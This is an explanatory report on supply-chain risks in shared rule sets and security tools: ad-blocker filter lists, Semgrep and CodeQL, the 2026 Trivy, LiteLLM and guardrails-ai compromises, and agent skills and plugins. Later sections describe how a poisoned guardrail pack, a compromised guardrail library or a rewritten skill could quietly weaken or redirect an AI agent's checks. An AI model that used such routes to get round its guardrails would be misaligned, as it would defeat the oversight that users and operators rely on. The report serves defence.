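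The affected ad blockers had more than 100 million active users. Neither the users nor the list authors had done anything wrong. The ad blockers' developers had assumed that a filter list could do little harm, and the new option made that assumption false.

Adblock Plus replied within hours. In *Potential vulnerability through the URL rewrite filter option*, Dornheim (2019) called abuse very unlikely because the company vetted everyone who contributed to its default lists and examined the lists regularly. The company had confirmed that no common list had misused the option, and concluded that users faced no current threat. It decided to remove the option anyway, and by 29 April, two weeks after the disclosure, all three ad blockers had fixed versions.

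Nobody has shown that an attacker ever used the flaw, so the company may well have been right about the risk. But its reasons were weaker than they sound. Vetting authors does not help if someone steals a trusted author's account, and it did not cover lists that users had added themselves. Sebastian also pointed out that whoever runs a list's server could send an altered copy to selected users and leave the public copy unchanged, so examining the public copy would not reveal the change.

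uBlock Origin was not vulnerable. Its maintainer had rejected the feature, citing security and performance. That decision protected its users from every list author, honest or not, and required no judgment about who could be trusted.

The rule language limits how much risk a poisoned list can add for a user. This table shows that limit for each of the four things an ad-blocking rule could do in 2018.

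| What a rule can do | What a poisoned list could do with it |
|---|---|
| Hide part of a page | Hide a warning or a price |
| Block a request | Break a website or one of its security features |
| Make an exception | Let ads and trackers through |
| Redirect a request | Run the attacker's code on some websites |

Agent guardrails vary in the same way. A pack that can only deny actions can disrupt an agent's work, but it can't authorise anything. A pack with allow rules can approve a harmful command that would otherwise go to a person. A pack delivered as hooks is more dangerous still, because a poisoned hook can do damage by itself. Someone choosing between two packs with similar coverage should prefer the one whose rules can do less.

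Even with the most limited rule language, an attacker who controls a release can delete rules from it, and users who rely on the pack will lose protection without seeing any suspicious code.

Less powerful rules may also be less effective. After the disclosure, one commenter on Dornheim's post asked Adblock Plus to keep a form of the option that a Chinese companion to EasyList used against video ads. The company agreed to keep redirects to resources built into the ad blocker, so list authors could still replace an ad with something harmless, but only from a fixed set. Guardrail vendors could make the same compromise by letting pack authors choose among built-in actions, such as asking for approval or moving a file to quarantine, but not supply their own code.

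The limits also give power to whoever sets them. Google announced in 2019 that Chrome extensions would have to declare their blocking rules in advance, within limits on number and complexity, and could no longer inspect and cancel each request themselves. Google's reasons were security and performance, and the change does restrict malicious extensions. It also weakened ad blockers, though developers disagree about how much. According to Vekaria and colleagues, it led to uBlock Origin's removal from Chrome's extension store in 2025. Gamba and colleagues note that Google sells more of the advertising these extensions block than anyone else. Its security argument may be sound, but users have good reason to want it checked by someone who doesn't sell advertising.

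### Paid exceptions in a default

Adblock Plus's own business creates a more direct conflict of interest. In 2011 eyeo, the company behind it, introduced Acceptable Ads, a programme that lets certain ads through by default. The ads must meet criteria such as size, placement and labelling, and large participants pay a fee. The Next Web (2015) reported that companies that gained more than 10 million ad impressions paid 30% of the revenue they gained from being let through. eyeo's *Changes to the Acceptable Ads Standard* puts the number of users at over 225 million.

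People install an ad blocker to see fewer ads, but eyeo earns more when its default lets more ads through. According to the Acceptable Ads website, however, nobody can pay to avoid the criteria, and about 90% of participants pay nothing. Adblock Plus says the fees pay for the staff who maintain and monitor the list of exceptions. eyeo says it handed control of the criteria to an independent committee and now only enforces them and supports the committee's work. German courts have upheld the practice of charging for exceptions.

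The committee is the best of these safeguards because it separates the people who write the criteria from the company that collects the money. But eyeo still enforces the criteria, so it judges whether its own paying customers' ads comply. The 90% figure is less reassuring because it is a share of participants rather than ads. The other 10% are the largest companies, and they may well supply most of the ads users see.

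In *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) analysed over 1,200 ads in the United States and Germany to test what the exceptions let through. According to NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds*, people using Acceptable Ads encountered 13.6% more problematic ads than people with no ad blocker. This suggests that the criteria leave out much of what users would object to, since an ad can be the right size, in the right place and clearly labelled, and still be misleading or unsuitable for children. It doesn't prove that eyeo bent its rules for money.

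uBlock Origin uses EasyList too but has no such programme, so the conflict comes from the software that installs the list and adds its own exceptions. A guardrail vendor could create the same problem by charging software companies for a place on its default allow list. Users could read every block rule in the pack and find nothing wrong with it. They would also need to know who had paid for the exceptions.

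## Semgrep and CodeQL: default rules for finding flaws in code

Semgrep and CodeQL are static analysers, programs that examine source code without running it and report lines that may contain a security flaw. Semgrep is made by a company of the same name, and CodeQL by GitHub. Both come with large rule sets that their users share. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports that CodeShield, a guardrail for AI-written code from Meta's Purple Llama project, combines Semgrep with text patterns.

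Researchers have tested Semgrep and CodeQL on thousands of known flaws. In most of these tests, the shared rules missed more than half of the flaws, often even when a rule for that kind of flaw existed. Two episodes from 2024 and 2025 show that users depend on the upstream provider's licence terms and the security of its delivery channel.

### One flaw, two methods

Suppose a website lets customers download invoices with these three lines of Python:

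```python
name = request.args["name"]
path = "invoices/" + name
return open(path).read()
```

The program takes a file name from the web request, adds it to the name of a folder and opens the file at that path. It doesn't check that the name is that of an invoice, so a customer could send a name that leads out of the folder to some other file. This flaw is called path traversal.

Semgrep compares the code with patterns that look much like code. The pattern `open($PATH)`, where `$PATH` stands for any expression, matches the third line. It also matches every harmless use of `open`, so a better rule lists `request.args` as a source of untrusted data and `open` as a dangerous destination. Semgrep then reports the line if it can follow the value from one to the other.

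*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) explains that Semgrep works directly on source files and doesn't need to compile the program. But *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) says the open-source version tracks values only within a single file. If one file read the name from the request and another opened the path, that version couldn't follow the value between them.

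CodeQL turns the program into a database of its statements, its function calls and the ways data can move between them. Each rule is a query on that database. For the invoice program, the query would search for every file path that outside data can reach without passing a check. The query can follow data through other functions and files, so splitting the program in two would not necessarily hide the flaw.

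The query still has to define what counts as a check. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, examined a CodeQL query for path traversal that accepted any check, even one an attacker could get around. With a query like that, adding a weak check to the invoice program would silence the warning without fixing the flaw.

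### Which rules run, and who writes them

Semgrep's free edition has more than 2,800 rules, and users can choose named rule sets for a language or purpose. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran three public sets on four WordPress plugins with known flaws. Semgrep reported 19 other issues but none of the known flaws. Four plugins are a very small sample, and the paper notes that other rules might have done better.

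Tang and colleagues used 170 Semgrep rules for C and C++, of which 154 were marked as written for the commercial product and only 16 as community rules. Only 61 had a severity of warning or higher, so a team that ignored informational findings would have ignored nearly two-thirds of the rules.

CodeQL has a standard suite of queries and a wider one, `security-extended`, which the user has to select. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) counted 124 queries in the wider Java suite, using version 1.11.2 of the Java query pack and version 2.25.4 of the CodeQL program. Someone comparing two CodeQL results therefore needs to know the program version, the pack version and the suite for each.

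*Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022) warns buyers not to accept a vendor's default settings, which are likely to make the tool look good and keep support requests down. For example, some tools learn a project's habits and report departures from them. If only a third of the developers check whether a certain function has failed, they may be right, but a default threshold would probably treat the unchecked calls as normal.

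Semgrep's staff write many of its rules, and outsiders contribute others through public repositories. GitHub also keeps CodeQL's queries in a public repository, where its staff review outside contributions. Both tools let rule writers test a rule on short code samples that it should or shouldn't flag. DefenseClaw users have no comparable tool for testing a pack.

These tests catch a rule that no longer works on its own examples, but an update can still make the tool miss a flaw that no example covers. Tang and colleagues cite a study that ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known vulnerabilities. After a version change, CodeQL stopped detecting 21 that it had previously found. That is a small number, but a team that relied on one of those detections would have had no reason to notice the loss.

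### How many projects keep the defaults

The largest study of scanner settings predates the wide use of Semgrep and CodeQL. In *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016) collected 168,214 configuration files, mostly from GitHub, for nine older tools. For six of the tools, they could compare the files with the defaults. Depending on the tool, 53% to 95% of these files changed at least one default rule, but typically only one.

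This doesn't mean that most projects customise their rules, because a project that accepts all the defaults may have no configuration file. If 300 of 1,000 projects had a file and 270 of those changed a rule, the other 730 (73%) would be using the defaults unchanged.

The customised projects also remained much alike. Custom rules made up less than 5% of the enabled rules for every tool that allowed them. Turning off a default rule makes a project different from others, but doesn't help it catch flaws that the default set misses. More than 80% of the configuration files never changed after they were created, which means few teams were adding rules as they learned about new threats.

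*Dealing with SonarQube Cloud* (2025) has newer data on another scanning service. It studied quality gates, the conditions code must meet to pass the automated checks. Of 265 projects, 75% used their organisation's default gate and 55% used the one built into SonarQube Cloud, so at least 20% must have used an organisation's default that differed from the vendor's. For these projects, the upstream was a team in their own organisation.

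There are no comparable figures for Semgrep or CodeQL. *CodeQLEAKED*, by the security company Praetorian, says most organisations simply switch CodeQL on in their repository settings. That is a practitioner's impression, not a survey, but it fits the older evidence that people rarely write their own rules.

### What seven Java scanners found

*How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) reports that three bug detectors missed the large majority of 594 known bugs in 15 Java projects. The tools mostly found different bugs. The study covered ordinary programming errors as well as security problems, and did not include Semgrep or CodeQL.

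Li and colleagues tested Semgrep, CodeQL and five other free scanners on 165 known security flaws in Java programs. A scanner received credit only if it flagged the right part of the code and identified the right kind of weakness. They also ran the scanners on the repaired versions to see which warnings remained. This table shows the four scanners that worked best together.

| Scanner | Flaws found, of 165 | Found flaws still flagged after repair |
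|---|---|---|
| Horusec | 21 (12.7%) | 6 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 17 (10.3%) | 16 |
| CodeQL | 11 (6.7%) | 5 |
| Semgrep | 9 (5.5%) | 4 |
| All four | 45 (27.3%) | 30 |

Together, the seven scanners found 48 of 165 flaws and missed 117, or 70.9%. Horusec did best even though it relies on text patterns, a simpler method than CodeQL's. One library skews the results, since it accounted for 38 of the flaws and no scanner found any of them. Without it, the seven would have found 48 of 127, or 38%.

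Shared blind spots explain little of this poor result. If the four scanners in the table had missed flaws independently, they would have found about 51 together on average, only six more than they did. Four scanners that each find 5% to 13% of flaws will miss most of them even when combined, however different the scanners are.

The combination also produced many warnings that were hard to use, because they remained after the developer had repaired the flaw. Horusec alone found 21 flaws, and its warning disappeared after the repair for 15 of them. All four scanners together found 45 flaws, but the number for which every warning disappeared was still 15.

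At least 90 of the 117 missed flaws had relevant rules that were too weak to catch them, and 3 had no relevant rule in any scanner. CodeQL had rules for the kinds of weakness behind 140 of the 165 flaws but found 11, and Semgrep had rules for those behind 79 but found 9. A rule pack's list of topics is therefore a poor guide to what it will catch.

Artificial tests were also a poor guide to how well scanners found real flaws. On a standard set of artificial examples, Semgrep scored about 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. A scanner called Contrast scored highest, at 84%, yet found only one of the real flaws. In the artificial examples, the whole flaw was usually in one short stretch of code, whereas a real flaw might start in one function and take effect in another.

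Li and colleagues used scanner versions from 2022, and newer results for CodeQL are somewhat better. In *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL's own queries found 20% of a different set of known vulnerabilities. QLCoder generates a separate query for each vulnerability, and about half of those queries flagged the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. CodeQL can therefore find many flaws if someone writes the right query. But QLCoder started from vulnerabilities that people had already found, while a shared default needs queries for flaws that nobody has found yet.

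### More warnings without better detection

Tang and colleagues ran Semgrep and several releases of CodeQL on up to 20,000 versions of C and C++ programs. Half contained a known vulnerability, and in the other half developers had fixed one. A good scanner should flag the vulnerable versions much more often.

| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
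| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Neither scanner did better than chance at distinguishing vulnerable versions from fixed ones. CodeQL flagged nearly three times as many vulnerable versions in 2026 as in 2021, but its false alarms rose just as fast. Counting only the vulnerable versions it flagged would have made this look like steady improvement. The higher paranoia levels of the Core Rule Set had a similar problem.

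Tang and colleagues counted any sufficiently serious warning in the files that the repair had changed, whether or not it concerned the known flaw, so the percentages are not detection rates. A warning on a fixed version could also point to a different, real flaw. Still, if the scanners had often flagged the known flaw and stopped flagging it after the repair, the two columns would differ.

One general Semgrep rule produced 63% of the findings that counted, much as a few patterns produced most of EasyPrivacy's results. Every Semgrep run reported success, but 79% of its cases had parsing problems or timeouts in the logs, so a clean report could mean that the scanner failed to read the code.

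*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested the two scanners on AI-written code against human judgments. People judged 39% of the samples vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of those, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Semgrep caught 54%, and 52% of its warnings were correct. Both did much better than in Li and colleagues' test, perhaps because the samples were simpler than real projects and the researchers looked for only one specified weakness in each. The study does not report how many vulnerable samples both scanners missed.

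Selecting wider rule sets may not help much with some kinds of flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code contained flaws, then ran Semgrep with all its rule sets, CodeQL with its wider suite and several other scanners. Together the scanners missed 88 of the 90 (98%). CodeQL's queries for numbers that grow too large to store look for untrusted input or a known unsafe pattern, while the solver works through the arithmetic itself. The sample included only flaws that the solver could prove, which favoured the solver, so 98% is not a general miss rate. Still, the result shows that several scanners together can miss many flaws when they all look for the same kinds of evidence.

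### A new rule within hours

A shared channel is most useful when everyone suddenly needs the same new rule. On 24 March 2026, the day a malicious release of LiteLLM appeared, Semgrep published a rule to help customers find out whether their projects used it. Semgrep's *Hackers Supply Chain Attack Moves From npm to PyPI* (2026) says the company sent the rule early that day to every customer of its Supply Chain product, which checks the packages a project depends on.

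This rule was easier to write than one for path traversal because it had to identify a particular package rather than a general kind of mistake. It could be published only after someone had discovered the attack. If a project had already run the malicious release, the rule could reveal the problem but not recover stolen passwords.

Semgrep released the rule to paying customers and directed everyone else to a public discussion where volunteers were collecting advice. How quickly users receive a new rule therefore depends on which channel they have. Users of the free scanner might reasonably, but wrongly, expect to receive the same emergency rules as customers.

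### When the upstream changes the licence

On 13 December 2024, Semgrep (2024) announced new licence terms for the rules it maintains. Companies could still use the rules internally, but other vendors could no longer include them in competing products or online services. The new terms also covered rules that outsiders had contributed to Semgrep's public repositories. Vendors had until 31 January 2025 to stop using the rules in their products.

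The scanning engine kept its open-source licence, LGPL 2.1. Some reports did not clearly separate the engine's licence from that of the rules, which matters because the engine finds nothing without rules. Semgrep says the rules were previously under the LGPL with the Commons Clause, an addition that already limited their sale. Semgrep also moved some of the scanner's output fields and its remaining experimental features to the commercial version.

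On 23 January 2025, more than ten competing security companies launched Opengrep, a separate version of Semgrep's engine (Babu, 2025, *Security Rivals Unite to Launch “Opengrep” Following Semgrep Clampdown*). InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* (2025) names Jit and Orca Security among them. In *Launching Opengrep*, Delbare objected to the restrictions on community rules and the loss of features such as tracking which findings a user had chosen to ignore.

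Semgrep had a reasonable commercial argument, since it paid people to maintain the rules and competitors were selling products that used them. The argument is weaker for contributed rules, whose authors may have expected them to be available to any scanner. The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm* reports that some of Opengrep's backers had themselves been criticized for their conduct in open source.

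Ordinary users of Semgrep could carry on as before. Customers of the other vendors were more exposed, because those vendors had seven weeks to replace the Semgrep rules in their products. The customers might not have known that the rules came from Semgrep. The fork protected access to the engine but did not give competitors the right to use Semgrep's future rules. Anyone building a product on a community rule pack for agents should therefore check the licences of both the rules and the program that runs them.

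### A version tag that an attacker might have moved

In January 2025 John Stawinski, a researcher at Praetorian, discovered that an automated test in CodeQL's public repository was publishing a debugging file that contained an access token. The token, a temporary password for automated work, had permission to change the repository. It expired within about two seconds, but Stawinski showed that this was long enough by using the token to add an empty file on a separate branch and create a new version tag, a name that points to a particular copy of the code.

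Users were at risk because, on every run, CodeQL's default setup fetched whatever code the tag `v3` pointed to. Praetorian concluded that an attacker could have moved this tag to malicious code, which every project using the default setup would then have run. Stawinski demonstrated the access by creating a new tag, but he did not try to move `v3`.

The risk was that a version name might lead to code the maintainers had not chosen. GitHub recommends pinning, but its default setup did not pin the code it ran, and users could not pin it themselves because they had no workflow file in their repository. The advanced setup also started with the `v3` tag, but its users could edit the workflow file.

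This weakness would have been serious even if CodeQL's rules had been perfect. A scanner has to read a project's source code, so malicious code running in its place could have copied private programs. The default setup could only read the repository, so it couldn't change the code directly. But Praetorian found that an attacker might have got around this limit through stored files that a project's other automated jobs reuse.

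Praetorian reported the problem to GitHub at 15:13 UTC on 22 January, and by 18:28 GitHub had confirmed it and switched off the test that exposed the token. Two days later GitHub published an advisory saying it had found no evidence of a compromise.

The official record, NVD's *CVE-2025-24362* (2025), classifies the flaw as sensitive information in a log file. That describes the risk to other projects, whose debugging files could have exposed passwords in the same way, but not the larger risk that one token posed to everyone using the default setup. According to a copy of GitHub's advisory published by CERT-RENATER, version 3.28.3 of the CodeQL action, which runs CodeQL on GitHub, stopped uploading the files responsible. Projects that followed the `v3` tag would have received this fix automatically, while those that had pinned an older copy had to update it themselves.

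## The Trivy, LiteLLM and Guardrails AI compromises of 2026

In March 2026, attackers moved a version tag that users relied on in Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. The researcher who found the CodeQL weakness never moved the equivalent tag for CodeQL. Through the compromised scanner, the attackers obtained the credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, the library for calling language models. In May, an attack attributed to the same group compromised guardrails-ai, a library for building guardrails.

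The attackers wanted credentials. Nobody has reported that they weakened a guardrail's rules, although in two of the three cases their code ran where it could have weakened them.

### A scanner that could read everything

Trivy checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it inside their build system, the automated service that tests code and publishes new versions. Like CodeQL, Trivy has to read a project's files, and a build system often also holds the passwords and tokens for publishing. Whoever controls Trivy can get access to the files and any such credentials in every project that runs it this way.

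The security company Snyk points out in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) that the attackers kept choosing tools with this kind of access. It lists Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS, a Checkmarx scanner that the group compromised on 23 March.

The attack on Trivy began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub automation and took a privileged access token. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones kept working. The project's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), explains that the replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with a working token could have stolen the new credentials and kept their access.

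On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected the version tags of trivy-action and setup-trivy, the helper programs that run and install Trivy on GitHub. Users had trusted that a version name always leads to the same code, but a project that had named the same version for years would now run different code without any change to its own settings. In trivy-action the malicious code ran before the real scan, so the results looked normal.

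| What the attackers altered | Available from (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub only | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |

Aqua Security says the team had identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 on 19 March. But according to the advisory's timeline, malicious copies of trivy-action remained available for another nine hours, and three days later the attackers were publishing again with separately stolen credentials.

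According to the advisory and Aqua's timeline, the attackers redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, but a passage Aqua added later puts the number at 75. Aqua does not explain the difference, which matters little to users because 0.35.0 is the only tag either account lists as safe.

Aqua's explanations of why 0.35.0 escaped also differ, and this matters more. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable releases, a feature meant to prevent changes to a version after publication. The later passage says the attackers left the tag alone because it already pointed to the newest code, the base for their malicious copies. It also says GitHub showed an "Immutable" label beside the redirected tags. After the clean-up, the team could not reuse those version names because GitHub treated them as permanent. The label can indicate that a version won't change after it is locked, but the version may already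 contain malicious code by then.

Pinning to an exact content hash gave better protection, but copies of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy without pinning it. A project that had pinned one of those copies would still have run the malicious setup-trivy if it scanned anything during those four hours. The same could happen to a pinned rule pack that downloads other files when it runs.

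### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Some organisations run it as a central gateway that stores their API keys for all of those companies. Compromising the gateway can therefore expose more credentials than compromising a typical application.

Every request and response passes through the gateway, so operators can also attach guardrails to it, for example to remove personal data from prompts. Both malicious releases carried harmful code in the gateway's program file. That code would have run alongside any guardrails and could have interfered with them, but the incident reports describe only the theft of credentials and attempts to keep access and spread.

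LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to look for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in this arrangement. The build system installed Trivy without pinning its version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM in that environment. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, although it only needed to read code.

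Snyk dates the token theft to 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases, and places it on GitHub's build service. Dholakia and Jaff, who are better placed to know, say everything ran on CircleCI, a different service. The date is also doubtful because, according to the advisory, the last malicious copy of Trivy was gone by 01:40 UTC on 23 March. Unless LiteLLM's build system used a stored copy, the attackers must have had the token for more than a day before they used it. If they got it through Trivy 0.69.4, they had it for more than four days.

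LiteLLM may have had time to prevent the attack. Aqua published guidance for users on 20 March, and by 22 March it was telling them to replace every credential an affected build could have read. LiteLLM confirmed that it had replaced its keys on the afternoon of 24 March, after the malicious releases.

A token that expired within minutes would have been useless by then. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, recommends Trusted Publishers, in which the build system receives a new short-lived token for each release. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers.

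### Forty minutes or three hours

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. Checking the files' hashes would not have revealed the tampering, because the attackers had published with LiteLLM's real token and the files matched the hashes PyPI listed.

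Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident when a bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company was the first to report the release to PyPI. When users began discussing it on GitHub, the attackers posted 88 automated comments in under two minutes and closed the discussion from a maintainer's account, so the closure would have appeared to come from the project.

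The sources disagree about how long the releases were available:

| Source | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 3 hours |

LiteLLM gives its figure in both Dholakia and Jaff's account and its *Security Update* (2026). PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine that stopped further downloads. PyPI also received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, which is hard to reconcile with 40 minutes. LiteLLM uses a much wider window in its advice, asking anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

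During the attack, users and build systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version automatically, based on the usual 15 to 20 million a week. The share would be about a third using Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day. By either estimate, a large share of LiteLLM's users automatically ran whatever code was published with its publishing token.

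Even if PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM at the first report, about half of the downloads would still have happened, assuming a steady rate. The attackers also published a malicious release of telnyx, the library for a communications service. PyPI's automatic system quarantined that release after reports from trusted researchers, but this took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than for LiteLLM.

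The number of victims is much less certain than the number of downloads, because one build system may download the same package many times a day. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that others still need to verify. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the larger figure counts stolen files and individual thefts, so the number of separate pipelines could be far lower.

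Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its dependencies. But in October, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported new malicious LiteLLM packages on both PyPI and Docker. This time the attackers had stolen GitHub access tokens and used them both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. After the March attack, PyPI had sensibly advised projects to require a review before each release, but a review adds little protection if an attacker can also steal the reviewer's access.

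### The malicious guardrails-ai release

The group blamed for the March attacks calls itself TeamPCP. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes how the group puts malicious code in a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of those who install it, and uses those credentials to publish malicious versions of the tools they maintain. The group's worm, Shai-Hulud, automates much of this process.

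A new wave of the worm spread in May. Google's open-source security team attributes the guardrails-ai compromise to this wave and to TeamPCP in *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws. The source code of one version of the worm also appeared online in May, so later attacks that use it may not be the group's work. Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August.

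Developers use guardrails-ai to check a language model's inputs and outputs. They can write their own checks, called validators, or install ready-made ones from the company's registry, Guardrails Hub.

According to the company's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an attacker published version 0.10.1 to PyPI at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it as malicious within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

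According to *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the security company Gurucul's summary of the project's fuller account, the attacker stole a Guardrails AI employee's GitHub access token and used it to start automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets needed to publish the library, so in effect anyone who could start a job could also publish a release.

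Gurucul compared the malicious version with 0.10.0 and found that about 15 lines had been added to one file and no other file had changed. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran a second program whenever an application loaded the library. An application that loaded guardrails-ai would therefore have run the attacker's program before the library checked anything.

Guardrails AI reports that its servers received no requests from the malicious version and that it found no evidence in its logs of user data leaking through its systems. This is some evidence that nobody abused the hub, but little evidence about the users' computers, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's server and could have sent stolen data there directly. The company still advises anyone who installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it.

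The advisory describes affected users as those who installed the version on 11 May, which is the date in California. The release appeared at about 01:00 on 12 May in UTC, which many build logs use, so someone who searched only the logs for 11 May could miss an affected installation.

The company also invalidated every API key for Guardrails Hub and for Snowglobe, another of its products. It scheduled the reset for 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious release. The advance notice let customers switch keys without losing service, but any stolen key kept working until the reset.

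The quarantine blocked the clean versions along with the malicious one. A new deployment pinned to 0.10.0 would have been safe from the attack but unable to get its guardrails from PyPI. The company told users to install that version from GitHub in the meantime. NVD later listed 0.10.2 as a clean replacement.

### A separate flaw in the validator hub

Guardrails AI also had a security flaw that attackers could exploit without stealing the company's credentials. When a user installed a validator from the hub, the library fetched a manifest, a file describing the package. The manifest could name a script to run after installation, and the library ran it without proper checks. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), anyone able to publish a malicious package on the hub could run code on the computer of every user who installed it.

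The flaw and the malicious release are easy to confuse, because both involve guardrails-ai and both let an attacker run code on users' machines.

| | Malicious release | Validator-hub flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 0.10.1 only | All versions through 0.6.7 |
| Access the attacker needed | The company's publishing credentials | Permission to publish a validator on the hub |
| When the attacker's code would run | When an application loaded the library | When a user installed the validator |
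| Did an attacker use it? | Yes | OSV records no case |

A team that had pinned version 0.6.7 would never have received the malicious 0.10.1, but it would still have had the hub flaw.

The flaw resembles the `$rewrite` option in Adblock Plus, which also gave people who published rules more power than users probably expected. That power is harder to remove here because validators are code. Even if the library never ran an installation script, a malicious validator could still do damage when an application used it.

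### How long a weakened rule might last

Neither problem is known to have quietly weakened anyone's guardrails. The changes Gurucul found in version 0.10.1 did not alter the library's existing checks. But an attacker with the same publishing credentials could have removed a check or made it accept what it used to reject.

The two-hour detection time is a poor guide to how long a missing check would go unnoticed. The malicious LiteLLM release crashed a computer, and the guardrails-ai release contacted an unfamiliar server, which monitoring software can detect. A missing check would do neither, and the application would seem to work slightly better because it blocked less. The closest comparison is the faulty encoding rule in OWASP's Core Rule Set, an honest mistake that lasted until an outside researcher reported it.

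Reading the public source code might not reveal the change either. In both the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, the malicious code never entered the project's main branch. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier published files with the corresponding source code, and they matched. Users of a rule pack would need the same comparison, because the files they install determine what their agents can do.

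### What a provenance attestation proves

Some packages in the May campaign carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records that show where and how a release was built and whether anyone has altered the file since. If attackers can get a project's own build system to produce a malicious release, that release will still have an accurate attestation.

The attackers published Trivy 0.69.4 by triggering the project's normal release process, which built the program with malicious source files downloaded from elsewhere. They also switched off a validation step. The advisory's list of malicious files includes a signature for the 0.69.4 container image, presumably because the release process signed it as usual. The advisory therefore tells users to check a signature's date as well as its validity. Version 0.69.2 passes because its signature dates from 1 March, before the attack.

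Attestations are more useful when an attacker bypasses the build system. LiteLLM's early findings suggest that the attackers did this in March by uploading their files straight to PyPI. If a project normally publishes attestations, a release without one is a warning sign, but only if users or their installation tools check for attestations.

Attestations can also help after an attack. In 2024, attackers compromised the build process of the AI library Ultralytics, then its PyPI token, and published four malicious versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says that attestations made it possible to audit the attack, though they had not prevented it.

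A valid attestation for a rule pack would narrow down where a bad release came from, but it would not show whether the person who started the build had permission, or whether the new rules were as strict as the old ones. Rules are easier for users to check than a large program. DefenseClaw's packs, for example, are text files, so comparing releases line by line would reveal a deleted rule regardless of how the new release was signed.

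## Agent skills and plugins altered after review

A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent follows to do a task, such as deploying a website. It may also include scripts and reference documents. A plugin bundles skills with other parts, such as hooks and extra tools for the agent. Users install both from registries, often called marketplaces, much as they install rule packs.

A reviewer or scanner approves particular files at a particular time. In three cases reported in 2026, agents could later load different files or follow instructions from outside the approved files. An agent can detect changed files by comparing what it installs with the approved versions, but this doesn't help when an unchanged file sends the agent to a web page that somebody later rewrites.

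### Why skills and plugins resemble rule packs

Skills, like other written instructions, are not guardrails, but according to The Hacker News (2026), agents give them roughly the same authority as a user's own prompt. One popular skill can therefore steer thousands of agents, each with its user's access to files and accounts.

Many plugins include an MCP server, a program or web service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard. A server on the user's computer is an ordinary program, so it can read files without proposing an action for a guardrail to check. Plugins can also include hooks, which can themselves be guardrails, so plugins are one way to distribute a rule pack.

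Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with all the user's permissions. Updates carry no content hash, so someone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment, unless the marketplace has pinned a version.

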